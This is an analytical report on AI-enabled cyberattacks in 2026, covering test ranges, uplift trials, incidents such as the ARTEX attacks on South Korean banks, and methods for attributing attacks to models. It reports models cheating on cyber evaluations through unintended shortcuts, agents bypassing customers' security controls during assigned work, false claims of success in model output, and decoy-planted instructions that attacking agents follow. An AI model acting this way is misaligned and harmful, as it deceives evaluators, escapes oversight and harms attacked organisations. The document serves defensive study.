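Several conditions made the test easier or harder than a real attack.

| Condition | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | Overstates what someone could do with the public version |
| A setup error gave the models extra access | Overstates their ability to break in from outside |
| A Windows security feature was off because it worked badly in the simulation | Probably overstates success |
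| The computers lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards | Overstates success against an up-to-date network |
| The models had no internet access | Probably understates success |
| The network had no cloud services or real users | Unclear: fewer ways in, but less to explore |
| No person guided the models | Understates what a skilled attacker with a model could do |

The setup error is the most important of these for interpreting the result. It let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines meant to stand in the way. Thesis9 reports AISI's view that the models effectively started with a foothold inside the network. The test therefore shows much more about spreading through a network than about entering one. The result is still relevant to real attacks, because attackers can often get a foothold through phishing or a stolen password. In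 the next version, AISI plans to run separate tests with and without a foothold.

Safeguards offer less protection on open-weight models. In July, AISI found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. If the same gap applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, an open-weight model of similar ability might appear between March and June 2027. This is only a rough guide, since AISI warned that its finding did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

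Another set of tests also points to rapid progress, but with more failures. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from FrontierCyber, a test in which models look for previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14 and 17 percent at each of these levels. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

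Oddly, both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. A challenge that seems difficult to a person may not be as difficult for a model, which is a reason to be cautious about any claim that a model has reached "expert level".

### Tests on industrial systems

AISI also has a range called Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system that the model has to attack without human help. Mythos Preview failed in April, but it got stuck in ordinary computer systems before reaching the industrial part, so the failure showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. This is the best public evidence that a model can complete such an attack alone, though in a simulation with no defenders.

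*Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 1 September 2026) reported on tests showing that Claude could help hackers develop attack strategies against programmable logic controllers used by water utilities and other industries. The finding concerns help for a human attacker, so it isn't directly comparable with Cooling Tower, where the model worked alone.

*AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 21 October 2026) describes a larger study by the industrial security company Frenos. Frenos gave ten models information about possible targets, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and asked them to plan the steps to a particular objective. It ran nearly 17,000 tests, including 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan. The models did not carry out the attacks.

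Three of the ten models produced a successful plan in roughly 90 percent of attempts. Three others that Frenos considered among the most advanced succeeded in 17.9 to 31.9 percent. The strongest foreign open-weight model did slightly better than those three, at 36.2 percent, while the strongest American open-weight model succeeded in 5.2 percent.

These differences are hard to interpret because Frenos did not name the models. The weaker scores may reflect less knowledge of industrial systems, or some models may have refused more of the requests. A refusal would show that a safeguard had worked, but it would not show whether the model could have done the task.

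The 90 percent figure probably overstates what the best models could do to a real plant. The researchers supplied information that an attacker would have to find, and a plan that looks sound may fail when a device behaves unexpectedly. But Frenos used a fairly simple harness, and its co-founder Harry Thomas said that a better one could have improved the results. Frenos sells security testing to industrial companies, so it benefits if they take the threat seriously.

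### People with and without a model

None of these tests directly measures capability uplift, meaning what a model adds to an attacker's abilities. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker on Zero Energy. To measure uplift, researchers need to compare two similar groups of people attempting the same tasks, one with a model and one without. The best way to make the groups similar is to assign people at random, which is likely to balance skill and motivation.

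The research organisation RAND ran a trial for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026 to find out how much access to AI would help attackers with less skill than experts. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes 157 participants attempting a set of cybersecurity challenges.

The uplift from AI in the trial was not statistically significant, according to *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). Participants with AI still generally struggled and almost never completed the harder challenges.

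The models may have helped even if the result was not statistically significant, because a trial has little chance of detecting a difference when almost everyone fails. Suppose that 2 of 78 people without a model completed a hard challenge, compared with 4 of 79 people with one. The success rate would have roughly doubled, but a gap of two people could easily be due to chance. The trial is good evidence that the models of that time gave no large benefit on its tasks, but it is weaker evidence against a small benefit.

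The title of the follow-up seems to contradict the trial. Sperisen and colleagues compared AI agents with humans in the follow-up and concluded that April 2026 AI made hacking ability much more widely available than 2025 models had, even to people without special expertise.

The two findings are compatible. In the trial, participants had to use the AI's help well, and many could not. An agent that completes a challenge alone requires less skill from its user. But the follow-up did not randomly assign novices to work with or without an agent, so its conclusion about them is an inference. That inference is reasonable for tasks the agent can finish alone, as long as the novice can set up the agent, get it to carry out the request and choose a suitable target. Repeating the randomised trial with current agents would test this directly.

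A much larger comparison suggested that skilled people gain more from AI. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that the training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not, in a three-day competition with 36 challenges. Experienced teams with AI were considerably more productive, while less-skilled teams did worse.

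The competition did not randomly assign teams to use agents, so the teams that used them may have differed from the others in many ways. For example, if beginners turn to AI when a challenge is too hard for them, AI could appear to cause their failures. Hack The Box also sells training, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that people need skills to benefit from AI. The finding is still plausible for agents that need frequent correction, because an experienced person is more likely to notice when an agent is pursuing a false lead.

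The designs of two other recent studies make uplift harder to measure. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compares one novice using an AI harness with 29 people who had entered a competition the year before. The study followed the novice for almost a year, so any improvement could come from practice as well as from the AI. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), participants worked with an AI assistant during a 24-hour contest while autonomous agents attempted the same challenges. Comparing the two groups can show what people add to an AI, but not how the same people would have done without one.

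### What the tests leave out

Zero Energy had software that could block some malicious activity automatically, but nobody investigated alerts or responded to the attack. The models therefore look more successful than they would be against a real company whose staff notice an intrusion, disconnect the affected machines and change passwords.

How much more depends on how quickly the company reacts. South Korea's Sh Suhyup Bank took 7 hours and 50 minutes to notice the attack it reported in November. At that speed, a company would still have caught a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run about halfway through, but the fastest run would already have finished.

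A hacking test without defenders may be fairly realistic for organisations that don't notice intrusions. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes authorised attacks by human testers from the US cybersecurity agency on two real infrastructure organisations. The testers gained extensive control of both networks, and only one organisation's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion.

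The tests also don't penalize a model for being caught. It can try one noisy method after another without losing its access, whereas defenders may shut out a real attacker after a single mistake. This risk adds up over a long attack. If defenders had a 5 percent chance of stopping the attacker at each of 32 steps, an attacker who otherwise made no mistakes would reach the end only about 19 percent of the time. A model might work more quietly if instructed to avoid detection, but that could take longer or fail more often.

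A success rate can understate the threat from real attackers, because they can try again or move on to another victim. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts has about an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. That may be enough for a criminal who doesn't care which company is the victim. Repeated attempts help less against a single well-monitored target, because each failure can alert its defenders.

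Models can also cheat by reaching the goal through an unintended shortcut in the test, which makes their scores overstate their hacking ability. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers have to read the records of each run to separate cheating from real successes. This can be difficult because good hackers also look for routes that the designers overlooked.

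The oddities of real systems can make an attack easier or harder. A forgotten old server may give an intruder an easy way in, and a test network designed by specialists is unlikely to have one. But real networks also contain undocumented connections and unusual software that could cause a model to make mistakes. Industrial sites vary even more, so success on one simulated plant is weak evidence that a model would succeed on another.

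Tests that count only successful attacks can also understate the danger to industrial equipment. Some of this equipment reacts badly to unexpected traffic or commands, as Sabin notes, so even a failed attack could interrupt an essential service. For example, a model that scores zero on a test range might still stop a pump at a water utility by sending unexpected commands over its control network.

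## How much do models add to attackers' ability in practice?

By late 2026, the best-supported benefit of AI to attackers was that they could attack more organisations in less time. There was much less evidence that AI made an attack on any one organisation more likely to succeed. Attackers can gain a lot from attacking more organisations even if each attack is no more likely to succeed.

### The arithmetic of uplift

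Researchers could in principle measure four parts of uplift: the chance of success per target, the time and cost per target, the number of targets attempted, and the skill the attacker needs. A simple formula connects them:

expected breaches = targets attempted × chance of success per target

An AI agent can increase the harm a criminal does even if it succeeds less often per target, because it lets the criminal attack more targets. In an example with invented numbers, a criminal has 100 hours a month for hacking. Working by hand takes 10 hours per target, so the criminal can attack 10 targets. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, the expected result is 1 breach. An AI agent needs only 15 minutes of supervision per target, so the criminal can attack 400. If the agent succeeds 3 percent of the time, the expected result is 12 breaches.

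The skill an attack requires affects how many people can carry it out. If five people who could never have hacked by hand each get the same results with an agent, the expected total is 60 breaches, provided they break into different firms.

The formula counts every breach equally, which is its main weakness. Twelve breaches of loan enquiry pages may do less damage than one breach of a core banking system.

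Real attacks provide some evidence on each part, but almost none of it includes a comparison with similar attackers who had no AI.

| Part of uplift | Evidence from real attacks | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Targets attempted | CyberCartel aimed its agents at more than 400 financial organisations | The number the group would have attempted without AI |
| Time and cost per target | In the 2025 espionage campaign, operators spent minutes supervising work that took Claude hours | Measurements from more than a few cases |
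| Chance of success per target | The French-speaking activist got into at least 14 of 42 listed organisations, or one in three | The success rate of a similar attacker without AI |
| Skill required | CrowdStrike judged the South Korean attacker to be relatively unskilled | A test of the same person with ordinary tools |

### AI or weak security?

The clearest argument over which factor mattered more is about the South Korean case. When Moon asked what AI had enabled the attacker to do, Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike answered "All of it". On this view, someone with limited skills got into several financial firms within a couple of weeks, and would have breached few or none of them without AI.

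Free programs for automating SQL injection, one of the tasks Meyers named, were available to unskilled attackers long before language models. But users still had to decide where to point them, understand the results and work out what to do when they failed, and an agent can do much of that as well.

Meyers also blamed weak security at the banks, which is consistent with regulators' finding that almost a quarter of 555 financial firms had deficient security. More broadly, YAC News' *AI now hacks on its own* (2026) concludes that most documented AI-assisted intrusions succeeded through weaknesses that defenders had known about for years.

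These explanations are compatible, because a breach can depend on both. Suppose that a novice attacks 100 firms under each of four conditions, with these invented results:

| | Novice with ordinary tools | Novice with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Firms have left known weaknesses open | 2 breaches | 15 breaches |
| Firms have fixed them | 0 breaches | 1 breach |

When the firms are careless and the novice has an agent, there are 15 breaches. Taking away the agent would prevent 13 of them, and fixing the weaknesses would prevent 14, so someone could truthfully attribute most of the breaches to either AI or poor security. Better tools for attackers can also make basic maintenance more valuable. In this example, fixing the weaknesses prevents 2 breaches when the novice has ordinary tools and 14 when the novice has an agent.

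Researchers could replace the invented numbers with measured ones by building copies of the breached systems, some with the original weaknesses and some without. They would randomly assign novices to attack these copies with either an agent or conventional hacking tools. RAND's trial also assigned people at random, but it used challenges instead of copies of breached systems, and its models date from 2025.

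South Korean regulators could estimate the effect of security without an experiment by comparing how often attackers got into firms rated adequate and firms rated deficient. They know which firms failed the security check, and they have a list of addresses used in the attacks, which could show which firms the attackers tried to enter. However, firms had until 8 October to fix problems before the results came out, so some may have earned an "adequate" rating by making repairs after a breach. Regulators would need to know how secure each firm was on the day of the attack.

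### The exposure window

AI can also raise the chance of success by giving attackers a working exploit sooner. When a software maker releases a patch, anyone can compare the old and new code and see roughly where the flaw was. Attackers who can turn that comparison into an exploit can then target organisations that have not yet installed the patch. The exposure window is the time between the first working exploit and the day an organisation installs the patch.

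Suppose a bank installs every patch 14 days after its release. If attackers need 20 days from the release to write an exploit, the bank is protected before the exploit exists. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 3 days, the bank is exposed for 11 days, even though its patching schedule hasn't changed. If it starts installing patches after 7 days, it is exposed for only 4 days.

A longer window raises the chance of a breach. If attackers have a 1 percent chance of getting in on each exposed day, 11 days give them about a 10 percent chance overall and 4 days about 4 percent. Fast patching helps less with zero-days because attackers can use them before a patch exists, so patching alone can shorten the bank's window but not close it.

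### How fast attackers produce exploits

*71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the security company Rapid7's finding that, in the third quarter of 2026, attackers began exploiting serious vulnerabilities an average of three days after public disclosure. A bank that took two weeks to install patches would have been too late for most of these flaws. Of the 43 vulnerabilities newly exploited that quarter, 34 required neither a login nor any action by a user.

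The three-day average covers only the minority of flaws that attackers exploit. It may also be too low, because a quarterly count cannot include recent flaws that attackers will first exploit months later.

Other figures measure from or to different events, so they can't be combined into a single trend. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* reports an earlier Rapid7 finding that, in 2025, the median time between a vulnerability's publication and its addition to the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities fell from 8.5 days to 5. The mean fell from 61 days to 28.5. This suggests faster exploitation, but some of the fall could have come from officials updating the list more quickly.

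CrowdStrike (2026) reported in August that, for flaws with public exploit code, 88 percent of the exploitation it saw came within 48 hours of release. In those cases somebody had already published working or partly working code, so attackers had less left to do.

In late August 2026, attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut's print management software before a patch was available. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, writes that after the flaws became public, security researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day. A separate campaign, which began four days after disclosure, hit hundreds of organisations, and the attackers probably used language models to write their exploits. The researchers' result is firmer evidence of what the models can do, because the researchers knew which tools they had used.

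AI may also have sped up attacks on BeyondTrust software, but only indirectly. An AI research agent found a vulnerability in the software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so by the seventh day. Greig (2026), *Google*, does not establish that the attackers also used AI.

Google's November 2026 finding is the most direct evidence that criminals have automated the whole process from patch to attack. The system, called exploit_agent, ran on a server its operator had left exposed to the internet. Whenever the makers of a popular web application released a patch, the system checked what had changed. If the changes pointed to a weakness, it wrote an exploit and used it without waiting for a person. Its operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

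The server also held data taken from victims, so the operator had clearly broken in somewhere. But it also held scripts for guessing passwords, a much older method, and some of the data may have been stolen that way. Riley gives no success rate for the exploits the system wrote. Google also has a commercial interest in the findings, since its post announcing them, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), promotes its own AI-based defence product.

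Google's researchers think attackers may find it more efficient to use AI on published patches than to search for zero-days. This makes sense, because a patch narrows the search to a small amount of changed code, while finding a zero-day may require searching the whole program. If the researchers are right, attackers don't need the most capable models to benefit.

Attackers were exploiting some flaws quickly before today's models existed. In December 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT, they were exploiting Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, within about a day of its disclosure. However, Log4Shell was unusually serious and easy to exploit, so many skilled people worked on it at once. An automated system can be used to work as intensively on flaws that would once have been too minor or too laborious to pursue. If AI is used mainly in this way, the fastest cases may not get much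 faster, but attackers will exploit more flaws quickly.

### How fast intruders move once inside

Patching does not remove an intruder who is already in the network, so defenders also need to know how long they have to react. Some intruders now leave them very little time:

- In the PaperCut campaign, one intruder gained control of an administrator's account for the whole network within minutes, according to the security company GreyNoise.
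- CrowdStrike described a criminal group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes.
- In a November alert on ARTEX, the FBI said that some intrusions had gone from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours, as YAC News reports.

These three times come from some of the fastest cases and are not averages. They also measure different things. The FBI's three hours include choosing a target and getting in, while the five minutes start after the criminals have taken over an account.

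AI may not account for the fastest times. The group behind the five-minute theft breaks into online business applications through single sign-on, which lets an employee use one login for many services. With such a login, criminals can use an ordinary script to download a lot of data in minutes. The ARTEX figure is better evidence about AI because the intruders were using an AI harness, but the FBI's alert covers selected cases and does not compare them with intrusions by humans.

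### What sector statistics can show

CrowdStrike (2026) reported in May that hands-on-keyboard intrusions at financial institutions had risen 43 percent worldwide in two years, and 48 percent in North America. In these intrusions, someone controls the compromised system directly instead of leaving malware to run by itself. The often-quoted 43 percent rise is equivalent to about 20 percent a year.

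It is difficult to draw a conclusion about AI from this number. CrowdStrike counts the intrusions it detects, mostly on systems it has some access to, and its announcement does not give the number of intrusions or of organisations monitored. If a hypothetical security firm found 100 intrusions among 1,000 customers in one year and 143 among 1,430 customers two years later, its count would have risen 43 percent with no change in the risk to each customer. Better detection could also raise the count without a change in risk. CrowdStrike may have adjusted for these effects, but it does not say so in the announcement.

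CrowdStrike also cites causes other than AI. The criminal group responsible for the most intrusions got in by deceiving people over the phone, then sold the access to ransomware gangs. Other attackers used stolen identities or abused business applications. AI can help with some of this, for example by writing a caller's script, but its contribution cannot be separated from the total.

The 43 percent rise is also weak evidence about the agents that attackers used in autumn 2026. The announcement came out more than four months before the attacks on South Korean banks, and for much of the two years it covers, investigators had published no cases of AI agents carrying out most of an intrusion.

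CrowdStrike also reported that criminals had named 423 financial organisations on leak sites, where they publish stolen data or threaten to, a 27 percent rise in a year. Criminals can exaggerate these lists, and victims who pay quickly may never appear on them. The count can therefore rise because more victims refuse to pay, even if the number of attacks stays the same.

Counts of suspicious activity by AI agents are even easier to misread, because they can include security problems that aren't criminal attacks, such as an employee's coding assistant opening a forbidden folder. CrowdStrike found that leads triggered by agents were growing 2.5 times as fast as those triggered by people. But in an interview with 방 (2026), in *크라우드스트라이크 "알려진 AI해킹 빙산 일각...6개 에이전트 추적*, the company said that AI agents inside customers' systems sometimes bypass security controls while trying to do their assigned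 work. Over six months, detections of this kind had outnumbered those caused by people.

CrowdStrike also has a commercial interest in these figures. It sells AI-based defences, and in the May announcement Meyers said that defenders had to "meet AI with AI". This interest may influence which figures the company publishes and how it explains them, though it does not make them false.

### What changed during 2026

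Sceptics can cite Rapid7, even though the company would profit from alarm. It found that AI was an operational component in only 8 percent of the threat reporting it tracked in the third quarter. Christiaan Beek, who leads its intelligence work, told Pogorelec that AI-driven discovery of flaws has surged but their exploitation "hasn't materialized", and that company boards often confuse the two. Rapid7 added that attackers were adopting agents more slowly than the technology was improving. Two months earlier, it had announced its second-quarter findings in *New Report* (2026) under the headline "AI threats are here".

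The 8 percent figure is a share of reports, so it does not show how many attacks involved AI. It probably misses some AI use, because victims and investigators often can't see whether an attacker consulted a model. It may also overstate AI's share of attacks, because attacks involving AI are more likely to be reported. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, says we can assume that all attackers use AI "in some capacity" and benefit from it. He and Beek could both be right if most attackers use models for research and writing and only a few let the models operate inside a victim's network.

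Sceptics also note that the techniques are familiar. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026), which covers research released around a major security conference in August, reports that AI was adding speed and scale without replacing existing methods. Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, reached the same view about ARTEX. Nor did exploited zero-days surge in the first years of widely available chatbots. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 that attackers exploited in 2025, within the range of 60 to 100 seen in the previous four years.

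Another statistic supports the sceptics less than it appears to. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a finding by the security company VulnCheck. Attackers exploit very few vulnerabilities of any kind. Google counted 141 that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, which is about 0.2 percent of the more than 67,000 new vulnerabilities that the US cybersecurity agency CISA counted by late September. The organisations may define exploitation differently, but the comparison gives no reason to think that attackers neglect flaws found by AI. VulnCheck's figure also leaves out cases in which a person found the flaw and AI wrote the exploit.

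The most worried experts see the number of flaws as a problem in itself. In March, Mandiant founder Kevin Mandia and the security specialists Alex Stamos and Morgan Adamski warned in an interview with Otto (2026), *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, that AI was finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Greig. More disclosures mean more patches to install, so the exposure window can grow at both ends, with attackers having exploits earlier and overworked staff installing patches later.

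Exploitation has risen too, despite Beek's remark. Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, which is an increase of about two thirds in the monthly rate. In *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), Google concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. It attributes the rise in exploitation to attackers quickly turning high-risk flaws into working attacks, not to a flood of new zero-days. But the count alone cannot show how much of the rise is due to AI, because attackers also had far more disclosed flaws to choose from.

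The best argument for concern is that reassuring statements have quickly gone out of date. In May, Google announced the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. In early September, it said it had not seen a fully autonomous attack system used against real targets, but by mid-November it had found one. Models have also taken over a hardened test network that nobody was defending, without human help, so attackers may not yet be using everything the best models can do.

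The evidence from 2026 leaves little doubt that automated attacks happen outside laboratories. It has also greatly strengthened the case that AI saves attackers time and lets them try more targets. The evidence is weaker that unskilled people can now do what only experts could before, because that claim still depends mostly on investigators' judgements about a few attackers. Nobody has yet shown how much of the overall rise in intrusions is due to AI.

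The sceptics' point about familiar techniques still holds, but it is a better guide to defence than to how much harm attacks will do. In the example of the criminal with 400 targets, breaches rose twelvefold without any new technique. If attackers keep relying on known flaws, organisations can still stop most of these attacks by fixing those flaws, but a firm that installs patches once a month will often be too late.

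## How can investigators tell that AI was used?

The best evidence of AI use is a saved record of what the attacker asked a model to do and what the AI agent did next. A breached bank almost never has such a record. Its logs show logins, web requests and commands, which could come from a person, an ordinary script or an AI agent.

### Five kinds of evidence

| Rank | Evidence | What it can show at best | Example |
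|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Session records from the attacker's server | Which steps the agent carried out, and on what instructions | South Korean banks, 2026 |
| 2 | Account records held by an AI developer | The same, but only for that developer's models | Espionage campaign, 2025 |
| 3 | Malware that calls a model as it runs | That its author built it to rely on a model | PromptSpy, the Android program |
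| 4 | Style of recovered code | That a model probably wrote some of it | The exploit Google announced in May 2026 |
| 5 | Pace of the attack | That the attacker automated something | First expert opinions on the South Korean attacks |

Recovered session records rank slightly above the AI developer's records because an independent firm can examine them and compare them with the victim's logs. Outsiders can't check the developer's records, although an attacker can't edit them. Comparing the session records with the victim's logs is necessary because model output sometimes includes false claims of success. The session records may also be incomplete if the attacker worked on other machines.

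Account records let a developer read what an attacker typed to the model, which victims cannot see. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, could therefore describe how little the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign typed, such as "yes" and "continue", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Hackers Use Anthropic AI for Hacking... 80% of Attack 'Automated'*. Klein also said there was almost no human involvement after the launch, a stronger claim than in Anthropic's own report, which describes operators approving the main decisions.

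Account records are less reliable for identifying who used an account, because some criminals use stolen access. CrowdStrike saw one campaign using stolen access make nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes.

Developers may also keep less data than investigators would like. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic introduced a system for business customers that combines automated misuse monitoring with zero data retention. The monitoring may flag possible misuse, but investigators may then have no stored conversation to read.

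Malware that calls a model contains instructions written for that model, so analysts can be fairly sure what its author intended. They can't tell from the code alone whether the model replied or helped. *Tiny Enough to Break In* (2026) describes a laboratory test of an agent driven by a small model. The agent got into a deliberately vulnerable machine when a scan showed an obvious way in, but it kept repeating similar commands on more complex services. An analyst who found such a program in a real network could conclude that the attacker had used AI, but couldn't tell from the program alone whether AI had made the attack succeed.

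### Style and speed

Analysts who judge code by its style look for features that models often produce, such as the made-up severity rating in the exploit Google described. ThaiCERT's *Konni Hacker Group Escalates Attacks, Uses AI to Develop Malware Targeting Developers* (2026) reports that the security company Check Point found signs that AI had helped to write a backdoor, a program that gives intruders continued access, making its code more structured and easier to customise. Good human programmers also write structured code, so structure alone is weak evidence.

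It is also hard to tell whether a document was made with AI. The South Korean security company Genians believes that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, used generative AI to produce documents that it sent to victims in 2026. The documents had similar layouts and writing styles, and some had emoji in their titles, which is rare in investment papers. Two also showed signs of having been made with a common programming library for creating Word files, and their creation times were 13 days apart, both within a minute of 5 a.m. The library and the timing suggest automation, but a simple program can fill in a template on a schedule without AI, so the case for AI depends on the documents' writing and design.

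Even when investigators correctly conclude that AI wrote the code, they learn little about the attack. The attacker may have copied the program from someone else who used AI to write it, and that person may not have been a criminal. CrowdStrike has described PhantomRaven, a data-stealing program that an AI model generated, as a tool for bug bounty hunting, in which companies pay people to report flaws.

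Small error rates can also produce many false findings. Suppose a model wrote 100 out of 1,000 malicious programs, and a detector flags 90 percent of those but also 5 percent of the 900 that people wrote. It will flag 90 programs correctly and 45 wrongly, so a third of its findings will be false.

The pace of an attack is the weakest of the five kinds of evidence. Lee reported that it led Lim Jong-in to suspect AI in the South Korean case, but an attacker can also work quickly with ordinary scripts or months of unseen preparation. A slow attack does not rule out AI either. GPT-6 Astra typically needed more than 42 hours when it took over AISI's test network without human help.

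Quick adaptation is stronger evidence of AI use than speed alone. A script repeats the steps its author wrote, while an AI agent can read an error message, try something different a few seconds later, and keep doing this for hours. A victim with detailed logs might notice this pattern, but would still need to consider whether a skilled person with good tools could have produced it.

### The South Korean files

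In the South Korean case, the public evidence became much stronger within days. Smalley reported that by 6 October officials already believed the attacker had used ARTEX. But the main public clue, the web page title, did not show what ARTEX had done or which model it had used.

CrowdStrike published its findings the next day. Coker explains how its researchers got from the attacks to the AI tools:

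1. They traced the attacks they examined to one network address.
2. The server at that address had an ARTEX installation and an open folder. The folder contained a Claude Code file with instructions in Chinese on how the model should carry out penetration testing.
3. That file contained the address of a second server, in Hong Kong, which they judged to be the attacker's main machine.
4. Open folders on the second server held Claude Code session histories, ARTEX settings and "memory files", which are notes saved for later sessions.

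Bot Mutiny reports that the targets in these records overlapped with those in earlier news reports, and that BleepingComputer said this overlap allowed the records to be linked to the breaches with high confidence. Matching names alone would be weak evidence of a link, because news reports had already named the affected banks. Matching times in the session histories and the banks' own logs would be much harder to explain as a coincidence.

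The files also showed that the ARTEX installation mainly used DeepSeek v4.1-flash and that the attacker ran GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 in additional Claude Code sessions. This is strong evidence that AI was used in the campaign, but it doesn't show that AI carried out every step at every bank. CrowdStrike said the attacker had also used conventional methods.

Three weeks later, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described a separate campaign in which other attackers had also combined ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model.

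### Claude Code and Claude

Many reports said that the attacker of the South Korean banks had used Claude. In *Hacker usa Claude para atacar bancos e acaba deixando pistas*, Fischer (2026) told Brazilian readers that a hacker had used Claude to attack banks. Coker identified the tool as Anthropic's "Claude AI model", and Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026) listed Claude among the language models used alongside ARTEX.

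However, Claude Code is a harness that can run models from other companies, and none of the three models that CrowdStrike identified by version was Anthropic's. In the sessions with GLM-5.3 or Grok 4.6, that model chose each action and Claude Code carried it out. Evidence that an attacker used Claude Code therefore doesn't establish that a Claude model took part in the break-in.

The records include requests that CrowdStrike describes as made to Claude. According to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026), the attacker asked where people sell stolen Korean data and which Telegram groups trade in it, and in another session asked for a security researcher's résumé. None of these requests was about breaking into a bank.

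It is also unclear whether a Claude model answered them. Someone reading a Claude Code session might write that the attacker "asked Claude", whichever model had replied. Bot Mutiny points out that BleepingComputer did not say which model ran in the attacker's other Claude sessions. Some may well have used Anthropic's model, which is the usual choice in Claude Code. The session histories could settle the question if they record which model wrote each reply. Anthropic's account records could also help, but the company did not respond to a request for comment from Reuters, whose article Claims Journal republished.

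The same confusion appeared in coverage of the campaign against government networks in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan. Cyber Security News (2026) called Claude Code and DeepSeek-v4-pro "two distinct large language models", which could lead readers to wrongly conclude that a Claude model must have helped with the hacking.

Investigators can't reliably identify the model behind an agent by asking it. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, and 13 of them falsely identified themselves at least once as the same retired Claude model.

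### How accurately can defenders recognise a model?

Pasquini and colleagues wanted to identify an attacking agent's model and harness using only what a defender can see. They built honeypots (decoy systems meant to attract attackers) and put valuable-looking passwords and keys behind seemingly routine procedures. Depending on the honeypot, an agent had to state its model's name, write short texts such as a risk assessment, or both. They compared the texts with samples from known models.

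| What the researchers used | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| The name the agent gave | 84–90% |
| The agent's writing | 36–54% |
| The name, or the writing if there was no usable name | 90–92% |
| The harness's technical behaviour (four harnesses) | 92% |

Agents gave at least one false name in about a third of the attacks, so the researchers ignored names that models often borrow and took the first plausible one. Random guessing among 15 models would be right about 7 percent of the time. Using the writing did better than that, but by itself it still led to the wrong model about half the time or more.

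The harness test relied on design differences between harnesses, such as how long each lets a slow command run. Claude Opus 5 was the only model that ran in Claude Code, so the researchers could not fully separate Claude Code's effects from the model's.

A bank cannot use these figures to estimate how likely it is that a suspected AI attack involved AI. Every attacker in the experiment was an AI agent, so the researchers did not measure how often their method would mistake a person for an AI. It also needs a decoy that collects the right information, which an ordinary loan enquiry page does not, so a bank can't simply apply the method to the logs of a past breach.

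However, the researchers have recorded some real attack attempts in a small trial on the internet. In one attempt, the decoy identified DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness, although neither the model nor the harness had been part of the experiment.

Pasquini and colleagues also summarise two studies with higher scores on narrower tasks. *Trace* (2026) used the commands that hacking agents ran on a honeypot to identify the model family, and was right in 98 percent of sessions, but it covered only seven models and one scenario. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun and colleagues, 2025) matched models' written replies to one of five AI vendors with 97 percent accuracy, which is a different task from deciding whether a person or a model wrote a piece of malware.

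Another method tests whether the attacker is using a model at all. The defender plants an instruction in the decoy that a model might follow but a human intruder would probably ignore. Pasquini and colleagues tried this in 30 attacks. The agents often responded, but none gave its model's real name. The method may therefore detect the use of AI without identifying the model.

### Who can see what

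| Observer | What they can see | What they usually miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a hosted model | Requests to its own models, and the replies | Requests to other developers' models, and the full effect on the victim |
| Company reselling access to models | Requests that pass through its service, if it keeps them | Anything the attacker does elsewhere |
| Victim | Activity on its own network | The attacker's instructions and the model |
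| Investigator with the attacker's files | Whatever the attacker saved there | Deleted files and work on other machines |

Nobody outside can directly watch an attacker use an open-weight model on a private machine.

The attacker in the South Korean campaign divided the work among models from several companies, so no single AI developer could have described the whole campaign. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller. If so, DeepSeek may have seen only the reseller's account, with the attacker's requests mixed in with other customers' requests.

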